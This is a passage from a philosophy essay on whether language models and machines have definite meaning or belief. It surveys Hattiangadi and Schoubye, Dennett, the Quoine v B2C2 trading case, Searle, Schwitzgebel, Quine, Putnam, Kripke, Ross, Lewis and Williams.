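A more recent version of the argument from borrowing concerns words rather than beliefs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models lack these intentions.

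Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the claim about intentions by considering ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a small flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they naturally take her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false. If it is false, her intention determines what "bat" means here, even though no listener could reasonably have understood her that way.

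They extend the point to words in general. Any string of marks could belong to endlessly many possible languages, so something must connect a speaker to the conventions of one of them. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and footwear in Canadian English. The necessary intention can be *implicit*, meaning that the speaker need not be able to put it into words. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and her intention consists in the fact that the animal concept explains why she spoke.

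Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model couldn't have implicit intentions like these, for three reasons. First, a model splits text into *tokens*, short strings of characters, and encodes "bat" in the same way whichever kind of bat the writer meant. Second, engineers use the same kind of network for images and proteins, so nothing in the design identifies the input as language. Third, training teaches the model to predict tokens, so if it intends anything, they say, it intends to predict the next token.

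The point about encoding is weaker than it looks, because although a model starts with one code for "bat", its later layers combine that code with information from the surrounding words. As a result, its internal state for "bat" usually differs between a sentence about caves and one about cricket, and the difference affects what it writes next. This looks rather like having two concepts, one of which explains what the speaker says. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that these states are only more strings of numbers, which we could interpret in many ways. But we could say the same about the firing of Sita's neurons, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye would still have to explain what makes her concepts definite.

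Their opponents include Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, who think that belonging to a community of speakers is enough. In their example, Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which Gödel actually proved. When she repeats the claim, she says something false about Peano, because she picked up the name from people who use it for him. A model also picks up names from people who use them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that Lucy must at least intend to use the name as those people did. If she liked its sound and gave it to her pet aardvark, she would not be talking about the mathematician when she used it.

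Hattiangadi and Schoubye also discuss Lederman and Mahowald's comparison of language models with photocopiers. Suppose everyone had written exactly the same texts, but in English*, a language with the same grammar as English and very different meanings. Training would have produced the same model, so the model is not sensitive to meaning. That seems right, but a photocopier would also have produced the same copies, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies are meaningful. Insensitivity to meaning therefore cannot be what distinguishes the two machines. A better reason for treating them differently is that a photocopier reproduces what an author wrote, whereas a model writes sentences that perhaps no author intended.

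If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, readers supply the meaning of a model's text themselves by pretending that a competent speaker produced it. They call this *ersatz meaning* and compare it to reading a sentence in a trail that an ant has left in the sand. They think the pretence is often worthwhile. For example, when someone asks a model whether any mammals can fly and it mentions bats, the reader gets a true answer by taking "bat" to mean the animal, though the answer would be nonsense if the word meant sports equipment.

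This argument doesn't depend on consciousness. An implicit intention, in the sense used in the argument, is a connection between internal states and speech, and a machine without experience could in principle have one. The argument also won't persuade interpretationists who already credit models with intentions.

### A vending machine in Panama

Daniel Dennett accepted that the content of an artefact's states depends on what people use it for, but he denied that human beings are any different.

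Dennett's example is a drinks machine that accepts quarters. When someone inserts a coin with the right physical properties, the machine goes into a state he calls Q. We would say that Q signals a US quarter, and that the machine makes a mistake when a worthless metal disc triggers Q. But the mechanism responds to the disc just as it does to the coin. The machine is a detector of quarters, rather than of quarters or discs, only because its makers and owners want it to detect quarters.

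Now suppose someone ships the machine to Panama. Between 1966 and 1984, American mints struck quarter-balboas for Panama from the same stock as US quarters, and a standard vending machine responds to both coins in the same way. In Panama, the state that used to signal a US quarter signals a quarter-balboa, and a US quarter is now the wrong coin, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

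Dennett thought that what the state signals when the first quarter-balboa drops in depends on how the machine got there. If the local Pepsi franchise chose it for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, it has correctly detected one. If it arrived by accident, the state means nothing on that first occasion, although it may soon come to mean something once people rely on the machine. Dennett thought there was no deeper fact about what the state means. He expected Searle, Jerry Fodor and Dretske to agree with him so far, because they all thought that such a machine has only borrowed content.

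Dennett extended the point to people by asking readers to imagine that they want to see the twenty-fifth century. They must spend four hundred years asleep in a capsule, so they build a robot to carry the capsule, find energy and avoid danger. With nobody awake to direct it, the robot has to make its own plans and sometimes bargain with other robots. It may adopt projects that its builder would have hated, and it can report on its own internal states. Dennett argued that if the robot has only borrowed content because its builder made it to protect a sleeper, then human beings have only borrowed content too, because natural selection built us as what Richard Dawkins called "survival machines" for our genes.

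Dennett concluded that human content is definite only as far as our functions and surroundings make it so. He imagined a tribe with a word, "glug", for an explosive gas in their marshes. The only such gas they have encountered is methane. When a visitor shows them acetylene, another hydrocarbon gas, they call it glug too. They are mistaken if "glug" means methane, but not if it means any gaseous hydrocarbon. Dennett thought that nothing about the tribe makes either meaning correct. Believers in original content will usually say that one of them is correct, even if neither the tribe nor the visitor could ever find out which.

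Searle's side can answer that a machine's content can derive from its engineer's thoughts, but natural selection has no thoughts from which ours could derive, so our content must be original. We describe evolution as having purposes only in the way that we describe a lawn as thirsty. Searle also thought that functions depend on observers. The heart causes blood to circulate, but in his view we call this its function only because we value survival.

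Dennett agreed that natural selection has no foresight and represents nothing, so "borrowed" is partly a metaphor when he applies it to people. His main point was to deny that anything beyond function and setting fixes what people think. Searle replied that each of us knows from our own case what we mean. Saul Kripke was drawn to the same view. He thought that a machine's errors depend on its designer's intentions, but he found it bizarre to suggest that we have no direct access to our own meanings.

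Dennett's argument undermines the inference from "somebody made it" to "its content is borrowed". It also raises a problem for Dretske's compromise, because if one robot's learning can give its states a function of their own, it is hard to see why selection over many generations could not do the same. But the basic corridor robot's functions come from its engineers' plans, so its content can be no more definite than those plans. If the engineers never thought about balloons, their intentions may not settle whether F is wrong when a balloon drifts past.

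### A court looks for the programmer's knowledge

A similar gap arose in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), where the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide what a company knew about contracts that its program had made without human involvement. Contract law had traditionally assumed that two human beings reach an agreement, as Fu explains in *Algorithmic Contracts*.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange where people traded bitcoin (BTC), ether (ETH) and other currencies. It also placed about 98 per cent of the *market-making* trades there, which keep a supply of offers available to other traders. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make the matching changes to its trading program. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing new orders in the market for ETH and BTC. Six days later, hardly any offers were left. As a result,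 the exchange's software calculated that two customers could no longer cover the ETH they had borrowed, and it automatically bought ETH for them at the best price available.

The best price came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its program normally calculated its prices from other people's offers. Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote nearly all of it, had foreseen that there might be too few offers, so he had given it a fallback price of 10 BTC for 1 ETH to keep it running. The usual rate was about 0.04 BTC. In thirteen trades at or just below 10 BTC, B2C2 sold about 309 ETH for about 3,093 BTC. At the usual rate it would have received about 12 BTC. Quoine noticed the next day and cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued.

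Quoine argued that the two customers were mistaken about the price and that B2C2 knew it. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that a majority of four judges upheld the ruling that Quoine was liable for reversing the trades. They reasoned that B2C2's program was *deterministic*, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input, and did only what Boonen had programmed it to do. They therefore examined Boonen's state of mind from when he wrote the program until the trades took place.

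The question was whether Boonen had known that only someone making a mistake would accept the fallback price, and had meant to exploit such a mistake. The majority agreed with the trial judge that he had not. He had started with a much higher price and lowered it to 50 BTC and then to 10. His main aims were to keep the program running and to protect the firm if something unexpected happened, and he thought trades at 10 BTC were unlikely. The majority also held that the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of the contract, which counted against Quoine whatever Boonen knew.

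The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought of these trades given the circumstances at the time, and he thought such a trader would obviously have recognised a serious error. On his approach, the error can count against B2C2 even if Boonen never imagined it. Quoine had made a comparable suggestion, that the court imagine the parties meeting on a trading floor just before the deal. The majority rejected this as wholly artificial because the parties had chosen to let their programs make the contracts.

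The case shows borrowed knowledge at work. B2C2's program registered that the market was nearly empty, which Boonen did not know at the time, but the judges did not ask what the program knew. They also had to deal with gaps in Boonen's thoughts, since he had never considered customers who traded with borrowed money. Critics of the trial judge's approach had complained that it required programmers to foresee the future. The majority answered that a programmer need only have had the general kind of mistake in mind, and that they would also count what the person running the program learned later. (None of this commits them to a theory of content. A court can decide whose knowledge to attribute to a company without deciding whether programs have any of their own.)

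Their reasoning fits learning systems less well. In the passage that SCL's *What is the difference between a cryptocurrency trading platform and a kitchen blender?* quotes, the trial judge limited his rule to deterministic programs, and the Singapore Court of Appeal did the same. But the Court of Appeal used "deterministic" both for a program that always responds to an input in the same way and for one that cannot develop its own responses. A trained neural network with its randomness switched off fits only the first description, because nobody chose its answers and they may surprise even its developers.

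If such a network had offered ether at 250 times the usual price, examining its developers' thoughts would have revealed what they rewarded during training, but perhaps no reason for the price. A court could still ask whether the operators noticed the offer and left it in place. If they didn't, there might be no human knowledge to attribute to the company, and the less a company understood its own software, the less it would count as knowing. Mance's test avoids this result because it doesn't require anyone to have had the relevant thought.

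### Experience as what makes a thought definite

The argument from consciousness relies on a finer distinction than any we needed for F. A woman who has never studied chemistry can want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H2O, even though water is H2O and whatever satisfies one desire satisfies the other. Searle, who developed the argument in the early 1990s, said that thoughts have an *aspectual shape*, meaning that they present a thing in one way and not in others. He argued that facts about behaviour and the brain are not enough to determine this shape. In his view, thinking of water differs from thinking of H2O only because of how things seem to the thinker.

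A natural reply is that we could ask the woman. She would say yes to a glass of water and no to a glass of H2O, and only someone with the concept of H2O would infer that the glass contained hydrogen. Searle answered that her replies help only if we already know what she means by "water" and "H2O", which raises the same problem. This is a fair answer to someone who considers her replies one at a time, but it is less clear that it works against someone who thinks that all her inferences and actions together determine what her words mean.

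Terence Horgan and George Graham (2012) gave a more explicit account of what experience adds. They think there is something it is like to think a thought, over and above any images or inner speech that accompany it. Philosophers call this *cognitive phenomenology*. Its supporters often compare the thought that a rabbit is nearby with the thought that undetached rabbit parts are nearby. Rabbits and undetached rabbit parts always occur together, so causes and correlations do not distinguish the two thoughts. Horgan and Graham think the experience of having each thought distinguishes it from the other.

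Ambiguous sentences give this view some support. Someone who hears "Frank hit the boy with the briefcase" can take it to mean that Frank used the briefcase to hit the boy or that the boy had the briefcase. The sounds are the same, but switching from one reading to the other seems to change the listener's experience.

Adam Pautz's (2021) theory does not require a special experience of thinking. He holds that sensory experience, such as seeing something red and round, has definite content of its own. He then adapts Lewis's method, so that the correct interpretation of a person is roughly the one that makes her beliefs and desires most reasonable, given her experiences and what she is disposed to do. If the corridor robot had a visual experience of a door ahead, that would be a good reason to believe that there is a door, and a poor reason to believe something about a sensor reading. On this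 theory, a robot without experience lacks the definite content from which interpretation starts.

An opponent will ask why the sensor's output can't serve as the robot's evidence instead. Pautz needs to reply that the output has no definite content until we interpret it, whereas an experience has definite content without being interpreted. Anyone who thinks that causes or functions can give a sensor state definite content will reject this reply, so his argument depends partly on the failure of causal and functional theories of content.

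### Abstract thoughts and beliefs outside awareness

Colours and shapes are the easy cases for these theories. Descartes pointed out that people can think about a figure with a thousand sides although they cannot picture it clearly. Their mental image would fit a figure with 999 sides equally well, but the two thoughts are different. If experience distinguishes them, it must be the experience of thinking itself, but many philosophers say they find only words and images when they look for it.

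Even if thinking of a thousand-sided figure feels different from thinking of a 999-sided one, we would still want to know what connects each feeling to its number of sides. The sceptic may also suspect that we judge the experiences to be different only because we already know we are thinking about different numbers. Horgan and Graham can answer that the content is part of the experience, so nothing has to connect the two. That answer is consistent, but it assumes that thoughts have definite content without explaining how they get it.

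The word "glug" is another hard case. A member of the tribe who has never heard of methane or hydrocarbons is unlikely to discover by introspection which of them "glug" means. The chemistry of the marsh does not obviously settle the question either, because methane is a gaseous hydrocarbon, so the marsh contained both. This is a difficulty for a reply that defenders of the theory may give, that experience fixes only how the gas seems to the tribe and the chemistry determines the rest.

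Pautz's theory does not require abstract thoughts to come with an experience of their own. But sensory experience does little to determine the content of thoughts about numbers or democracy, so that content must depend mostly on standards of reasonableness. A machine's states might meet those standards as well as a person's do.

Most human beliefs are unconscious most of the time. A sleeping woman still believes that Paris is the capital of France. Searle allowed for this with his *connection principle*, which says that an unconscious state is a mental state with an aspectual shape only if it could become conscious. On his view, while the woman sleeps, her belief is just a feature of her brain that can cause conscious thoughts.

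But then a state that nobody is experiencing can have definite content because of what it can cause. If effects on later conscious thought can give a state definite content, someone might ask why effects on reasoning and action cannot. The principle also needs a restriction. Suppose we connect F to an implant in a caretaker's brain, so that whenever F is 1 he consciously thinks that the corridor is blocked. Searle would hardly say that the robot now has a belief. Presumably the conscious thought must belong to the same mind as the unconscious state, so the principle needs an account of what makes something part of a mind.

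Searle also accepted that some states psychologists talk about are not mental, because they could never become conscious. An example is the unconscious rules linguists use to explain how people understand grammar. Many psychologists find this consequence unacceptable.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) observe in *AI Wellbeing* that most theories of belief do not require conscious experience. They argue that if an advanced alien species contacted us, we could know that its members had beliefs while remaining unsure whether they were conscious. This seems plausible, but Horgan and Graham could agree that we would say the aliens had beliefs and still doubt that beliefs without experience would have definite content.

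### Belief with an asterisk

Eric Schwitzgebel proposes a way to keep describing robots while these disagreements continue. His *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* treats a belief as something like a personality trait. To believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so, to avoid wearing them, to feel revolted at the sight of them, and so on. The kind of brain or circuitry that supports these dispositions does not matter. But some of them are dispositions to have conscious experiences, so a being without experiences is at best a borderline case of a believer.

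Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object that, to their knowledge, Schwitzgebel had given no argument that his view explains more than a view that leaves experience out. His paper on superficialism offers a practical reason to include experience in the concept of belief. When people ask what a friend believes, they want to know what she inwardly thinks and feels as well as what she will do. This reason doesn't show that experience makes the content of a belief definite, and Schwitzgebel doesn't claim that it does.

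He expects researchers to disagree for a long time about whether AI systems are conscious. In the meantime, he suggests using "belief*" for a state with the right dispositions to act and reason, whether or not any experience goes with it. A language model believes* something if it consistently says so when asked, rarely denies it, relies on it when it is relevant, draws the obvious conclusions from it, and does not change its answer without new evidence.

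In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, gave iron the atomic number 27, then listed cobalt as number 27 and changed its answer to cobalt. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs and sometimes the reverse. He concluded that the models probably had no beliefs* on these subjects, although they might well believe* that Paris is the capital of France. Developers have since replaced both models, so the examples illustrate his test but may not describe current systems.

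His other main example is a robot that helps nurses. It has learned that the pills are in the second drawer, but someone moves them while it is away. At pill time the robot goes to that drawer, finds it empty, asks whether somebody has moved the pills, and then searches for them or calls for help. It would be natural to say the robot believed the pills were in the drawer. Schwitzgebel thinks that people will soon tire of saying the asterisk, and that the ordinary meaning of "belief" may change as a result.

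By this standard the corridor robot believes* very little, since all it does with F is turn back. The nursing robot's dispositions are rich enough to exclude some rival contents. For example, a state about only its own sensor readings would not explain why it asks about the pills. Its dispositions might not exclude every rival, though, and opinions differ on whether that would distinguish it from a nurse. If Horgan and Graham are right, the nurse's experience of thinking about the pills makes her belief definite in a way that no belief* could be. If Dennett is right, only what the nurse and the robot do, what their states are for, and where they are can make the content of either one's states definite.

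## The view that physical facts never settle a single content

Perhaps the nurse's belief has no definite content either. W. V. O. Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that a complete physical description of a speaker would not settle what her words mean. If he was right, F's lack of a single content has little to do with how simple the corridor robot is.

Quine imagined a linguist studying the language of a people no outsider has met. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But anyone who points at the rabbit also points at undetached rabbit parts and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but first she has to translate the word for "the same as". If she takes it to mean "part of the same animal as", the speaker's answers fit "rabbit part" just as well. Quine thought that by adjusting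 enough other translations, she could write two complete translation manuals that both fit everything the speakers say or would say.

More evidence would not help the translator because, as Bostrom explains in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, Quine thinks there is nothing further to find. Quine accepted physics as his standard of fact. Two manuals that translate "gavagai" differently can both fit every physical fact about the speaker's body and surroundings, so by that standard they do not differ on any matter of fact. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the thesis covers whole sentences as well as what single words refer to. Quine still thought that many translations are right and many are wrong, and denied only that there is always just one right translation.

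Quine never wrote out two complete manuals of this kind for a real language, so one might doubt that they exist. Hilary Putnam found a method that is certain to produce rival interpretations, at least of what names and predicates refer to.

### Shifting the names on a map

F has no parts that could refer to anything, so suppose engineers give the robot a map of three rooms: a kitchen, a lab and a store. The robot calls them R1, R2 and R3 and keeps a list of sentences about which rooms are blocked. Currently only the lab is blocked, and the list is correct.

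We can arrange the rooms in a circle that runs from the kitchen to the lab to the store and back to the kitchen. We then reinterpret each name as referring to the next room, so R1 now refers to the lab, R2 to the store and R3 to the kitchen. To compensate, we let BLOCKED apply to a room when the room before it is blocked.

| Stored sentence | Usual interpretation | Shifted interpretation | Truth value on both |
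|---|---|---|---|
| not BLOCKED(R1) | The kitchen is not blocked | The room before the lab is not blocked | true |
| BLOCKED(R2) | The lab is blocked | The room before the store is blocked | true |
| not BLOCKED(R3) | The store is not blocked | The room before the kitchen is not blocked | true |

The room before the store is the lab, so the two interpretations of BLOCKED(R2) are true in exactly the same circumstances. If a caretaker clears the lab, both become false.

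The general method starts with any one-to-one reshuffling f of the things in the world. A name that referred to x now refers to f(x), and a predicate that applied to x now applies to f(x). Relations shift in the same way, so a sentence about a door between two rooms also keeps its truth value. *The Model-Theoretic Argument*, a short PhilPapers summary of Putnam's reasoning, describes a reinterpretation in which "cat" applies to things that might be cherries.

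Unlike the rival contents of F, which differed on whether F was accurate when a balloon drifted past, these interpretations always agree on when the map is accurate, so no test of the robot's behaviour could separate them. The argument threatens the idea that R2 is *about* the lab, but it doesn't affect when BLOCKED(R2) is true.

Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, restated a more damaging version of Putnam's argument. Suppose an interpretation only has to make the stored sentences true, and the robot mistakenly lists R1 as the one blocked room when the blocked room is really the lab. If we interpret R1 as the lab and R2 as the kitchen, the list is true. We can do the same for almost any theory in almost any world, provided the theory is consistent, so that some arrangement of things would satisfy it, and the world contains enough things for us to copy that arrangement. The robot's map could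 then hardly ever be wrong. Lewis notes that the mathematician M. H. A. Newman had anticipated the argument in 1928.

Putnam was attacking a form of realism according to which even an ideal theory, one that passes every test we could set, might be false. He did not conclude that our words refer to nothing in particular.

### Addition, quaddition and the adding machine

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) contains a different argument, in which the rival interpretations disagree about cases that nobody has yet met. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, Kripke offered it as Wittgenstein's argument in the form that had struck him.

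Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that she used "plus" in the past for another function, *quaddition* or "quus", which Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, writes as follows:

x ⊕ y = x + y if both x and y are less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

If she meant quus, she should have answered 5. The number 57 is only an example. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* points out, there will always be some number larger than any she has dealt with, so the sceptic can define quus to differ from plus starting at that number.

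Her past answers fit both functions. She may say that she was following a rule, such as counting out two heaps of marbles and then counting them together, but the sceptic can ask whether "count" meant counting or something that agrees with counting only for small heaps. She may appeal to what she would have said if asked, but some numbers are so long that she would die before hearing them. She also tends to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry a digit, and we can call them mistakes only if we already know which function she meant. Finally, a tendency to say 125 doesn't by itself make 125 the answer she ought to give.

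The sceptic concludes that no physical or mental fact makes it true that she meant plus. The argument applies to anything with content, including F. F might mean "the corridor is blocked" until some future date and something else afterwards.

Kripke denied that building a machine to embody the right function would settle the content, for reasons that an ordinary circuit illustrates. Suppose the robot has an adder that can hold whole numbers from 0 to 255. When it receives 200 and 100, it passes its limit, starts again from 0, and gives 44. We could say that the circuit adds but goes wrong when the sum is too large, or that it correctly computes a function that agrees with addition up to 255 and subtracts 256 from larger sums. The wiring is the same whether the numbers are distances in centimetres, which would make 44 an error, or compass headings in 256ths of a full turn, which would make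 it right. A larger adder would only raise the limit, because every physical machine is finite.

Machines also break down, and what counts as a breakdown depends on which program the machine is meant to run. *Kripke contra computationalism* (Feser, 2012) explains that a machine with a stuck gear could be running some eccentric program perfectly, and that under that program a gear that doesn't stick could be the faulty one. Kripke thought the designer's intentions determine which program the machine is meant to run. But this answer relies on what a person means, which is what we were hoping to explain.

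According to functional theories, what counts as a malfunction depends on past selection. But earlier machines performed only finitely many sums, and a quus-like function fits all of them, so a functional theorist needs another reason to prefer addition.

Kripke remarked in a footnote that we can view any concrete object as an imperfect realization of many programs. This is weaker than the claim that any object implements any program. He then asked which program a human organism should count as running, and whether it computes plus or quus.

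### How one premise leads to opposite verdicts

Three claims cannot all be true: that physical facts never single out one content, that human thinking is wholly physical, and that some human thoughts have one definite content. Quine accepted the first two and gave up the claim that some thoughts have definite content. On his view, the content of thought is equally indefinite in people and machines, because both are physical systems. The philosopher James Ross agreed with Quine that physical facts never single out one content, but he was sure that our thoughts have definite content, so he denied that thinking is wholly physical.

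In *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, Ross (1992) began with arithmetic and logic. Someone who squares 4 is doing something that would have given 25 for 5 and that has a right result for every other number, including those too long to write down. Someone who reasons "if p then q; p; therefore q" is reasoning validly because no argument of that form leads from truth to falsehood. If her thought were indeterminate between that form and one that sometimes does, nothing would make her reasoning valid. So Ross held that the whole form must be present in the single act of thinking, and that the list of inputs and outputs trails behind it like the tail of a comet.

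He then argued that no physical process can have a form of this kind. For any machine that seems to add, we can define another function whose results differ from addition's only after the likely end of the universe. Even infinitely many outputs would not settle which function the machine computes, since two functions can agree on all the even numbers and differ on the odd ones. Kripke's sceptic would say that there is no fact about whether the machine adds. Ross, who wrote that "the machine adds the way puppets walk", thought that this understates the result, because if the machine realizes no one function to the exclusion of the others, it is not adding.

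Ross's argument is less convincing for very simple tasks. If the corridor robot's sensor has only 256 possible readings, an engineer can try them all in a few minutes and see which ones set F to 1. With no reading left untried, a rival to the threshold rule would have to change over time or with some circumstance the engineer didn't test. Ross could answer that a rule that changes in the year 3000 is still a rival, but his argument would then depend on treating that rule as no worse than the ordinary one.

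The obvious reply to Ross is that people only simulate addition too. He thought this was unacceptable because it would mean that nobody has ever really done logic or mathematics. He also thought it was self-defeating, because to deny that we add, we must have a definite idea of adding, which already requires the sort of thought being denied. Wein (2013), in *Purity of form and function*, sees no good reason to accept that logical thinking needs these "pure forms", while Feser (2013), in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, defends Ross against several critics.

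Ross's reply does make it hard to state the sceptical view in definite terms. But it doesn't explain what makes a thought definite, and neither does calling the thought immaterial. An immaterial thinker would also have considered only finitely many sums, and we could still ask why she grasped plus rather than quus. Lewis put a similar question to Putnam, who had exempted supernatural ways of grasping things from his argument. Lewis asked why grasping a cat with "noetic rays" should let us refer to her more definitely than holding her in our hands.

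Ross also admitted that his conclusion is harder to establish for thought in general than for logic and arithmetic. Someone who accepts the conclusion for addition could consistently doubt that a belief about a blocked corridor is equally definite.

### Causal links and the charge of more theory

If human thought is both physical and definite, physical facts must rule out all but one of the contents a thought could have. In *The Persistence of Indeterminacy*, Papic (2025) tests causal theories of reference, teleosemantics and theories based on conscious experience against Kripke's challenge, and concludes that none identifies what gives a representation its content.

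One could first try to settle which room R2 stands for on the room map by its connection to the lab. When the robot passes the lab, its sensor updates the entry for R2. When its program looks up R2 as a destination, the robot drives to the lab. The store has no such connection to R2, so the shifted interpretation seems to assign R2 the wrong room.

Putnam replied that this is just more theory. Suppose we add "R2 is causally connected to the lab" to everything else we believe. We can reinterpret this sentence too. We let "the lab" refer to the store, and let "causally connected" hold between a name and a room when the name is in fact causally connected to the room *before* it. The sentence is still true when read this way, so adding it does not rule out the shifted interpretation.

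Lewis replied that Putnam had mistaken the requirement. A correct interpretation has to *conform* to the causal connections, not just make our sentences about them true. The robot's list contains no sentences about causes, but its sensor is connected to the lab whatever anyone writes about the connection.

The sceptic can still ask what gives our word "cause" a definite meaning. If we answer by pointing to the causes of our use of the word, the sceptic can repeat the question. Lewis conceded that nobody could win an argument under these rules, but replied that the causal account might still be true. He thought Putnam wrongly assumed that our words refer as they do only because we have stipulated it. Lewis seems right. If we had to establish the meaning of every word in an explanation before we could use it, we couldn't explain why a motor overheats, let alone why R2 refers to the lab. But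 a sceptic who insists that nothing except us could interpret our words will not accept Lewis's reply.

Causal theories have a further difficulty that doesn't depend on reinterpreting the word "cause". Williams (2021), in *Reply to Critics*, considers theories on which a state represents whatever it has the function of being produced by. Given the circle of rooms, the lab is blocked exactly when the store comes after a blocked room. A state with the function of being produced by one of these conditions therefore also has the function of being produced by the other, unless causes or functions can differ between conditions that necessarily occur together. Williams did not want to assume that they can.

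One could object that light travels to the sensor from the lab's doorway and not from the store. This objection treats the lab's being blocked as a genuine event, and the store's coming after a blocked room as a mere redescription of it. Lewis drew this sort of distinction in *New Work*, using the example of a lump of butter melting on a hot pan. Rapidly moving molecules cause the butter to melt. We can also say that the pan contains whatever plays the role of heat, but Lewis denied that this describes a second event that also melts the butter, because he thought it involved too unnatural a property. A causal reply to the shifted map therefore seems to need some distinction between natural and unnatural properties.

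Even with that distinction, a name's causes may leave several candidates for what it refers to. The robot's sensor is connected to the lab through the lab's doorway, so R2 might refer to the doorway, the lab, or the lab during the present week. Philosophers call this the *qua problem* (*qua* means "as"), because the causal connection does not determine what the name picks the thing out *as*.

### Natural properties and reasonable thinkers

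Lewis thought the missing constraint lay in the things we refer to. Most collections of things are arbitrary, such as the coffee in a cup, a nearby sparrow and someone's left shoe. A few follow real similarities and differences in nature, and these are the most *eligible* to be what a word refers to. He took the idea from G. H. Merrill, who had recommended it to realists but was not one himself.

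Things can also be more or less eligible. Lewis compared Bruce, a cat, with the cat-shaped chunk of air and other matter that is always a few steps behind him. The density and chemistry of the matter change abruptly at Bruce's boundary, but not much changes at the chunk's. A word we use when Bruce walks in should therefore refer to Bruce.

The usual interpretation of the room map does better on this test. Whether a room is blocked depends mostly on what is in its own doorway, but whether it comes after a blocked room depends on another room's doorway. Similarly, quaddition changes its rule at an arbitrary point and addition doesn't, so a preference for natural functions would imply that the woman who answered 125 meant addition, as she thought.

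It helps less with F. The content "the reading is below the threshold" is arguably closer to physics than "the corridor is blocked", so naturalness alone might favour the content that makes F least like a belief. But Lewis balanced naturalness against other requirements, such as making most of what we say true, and expected some moderate indeterminacy to remain. In a footnote he allowed that Quine's rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts might be hardly less eligible than rabbits.

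Sceptics can reject the idea that nature has these divisions. In *Putnam's Paradox*, van Fraassen (1997) calls Lewis's position "anti-nominalism" because it requires classes to be real and to divide into arbitrary and natural ones. Putnam called the idea "medieval-sounding". Lewis answered that physicists claim to discover natural properties such as mass and charge, and that a physicalist should accept their claim.

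But a sceptic could accept all of that and still ask why the right interpretation should favour natural properties. We can't answer that we intend our words to refer to them, because Putnam could treat that intention as more theory to be interpreted. Lewis's main reason was that our words plainly have fairly definite meanings, so something must give them those meanings. He considered this more certain than the premises of any argument against it, but Quine would not have granted it.

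Lewis's principles for interpreting Karl suggest another way to exclude rivals, which is to choose the interpretation that makes the subject reasonable. Williams argues that a shifted interpretation makes a thinker less reasonable, and his explanation involves natural properties. This is hard to see at first in the map example. The robot avoids the lab because it believes the lab is blocked and has the goal of avoiding blocked rooms. If we shift its beliefs and goals together, the new ones are satisfied in the same circumstances as the old, so they seem to give it equally good reasons to turn away.

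### Williams on perception and thought

Williams (2020), in *The Metaphysics of Representation*, builds a theory in which functions fix the content of perception and rationality fixes the content of belief. Language is a third layer, which gets its content from thought by convention. The theory starts from simple devices, such as the metal strip in a thermostat, which bends as the temperature changes (Williams 2021, a summary also called *The Metaphysics of Representation*). When the thermostat works properly, a certain range of room temperatures produces a certain bend, so the bend represents that range.

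Williams doesn't think beliefs work this way, because they can be false without any malfunction. For example, Sally may have good evidence that her garden wall will be standing tomorrow, but the wall may still fall. So he uses the content of perception as evidence for interpreting belief. Pautz, in *The Metaphysics of Representation, by J. Robert G. Williams*, notes that Lewis inspired this part of the theory. Like Pautz's own theory, it favours the interpretation that makes the person most reasonable, but it holds that functions, rather than conscious experiences, fix the content of the person's evidence.

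Suppose the room-map robot can learn, and after a month it concludes that rooms with wet floors tend to be blocked. On the usual interpretation, this is a sensible hypothesis, since cleaners close the rooms they mop. On the shifted interpretation, the robot has concluded that rooms that come after wet rooms tend to come after blocked rooms. Williams thinks such bizarre properties are unfit for genuine explanations, so the robot is less responsive to its evidence on this interpretation.

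This answer is better than simply preferring natural properties, because it explains why those properties matter to interpretation. But it applies only to a robot that forms hypotheses. If the robot merely copies sensor results into a list of three sentences, it isn't explaining anything, and the answer gives us little reason to reject the shifted interpretation.

A sceptic may also object that the two hypotheses about wet floors are true in exactly the same circumstances. Williams must hold that one can still be a better explanation than the other because of the properties it is built from. Imogen Dickie raised a related objection. She imagined a world in which Sally sees red balls turn upwards and concludes that all red balls do, when in fact a demon is hitting the balls with a tennis racquet on a whim. Dickie argued that redness explains nothing there, so Williams's theory would give no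 more reason to think Sally's concept is about redness than about some twisted substitute. Williams replied that a hypothesis can be a good explanation of someone's evidence without being true. To defend this, he had to say that the demon's world is abnormal even for those who live in it, because in a normal world every property fit for explanations does explain something.

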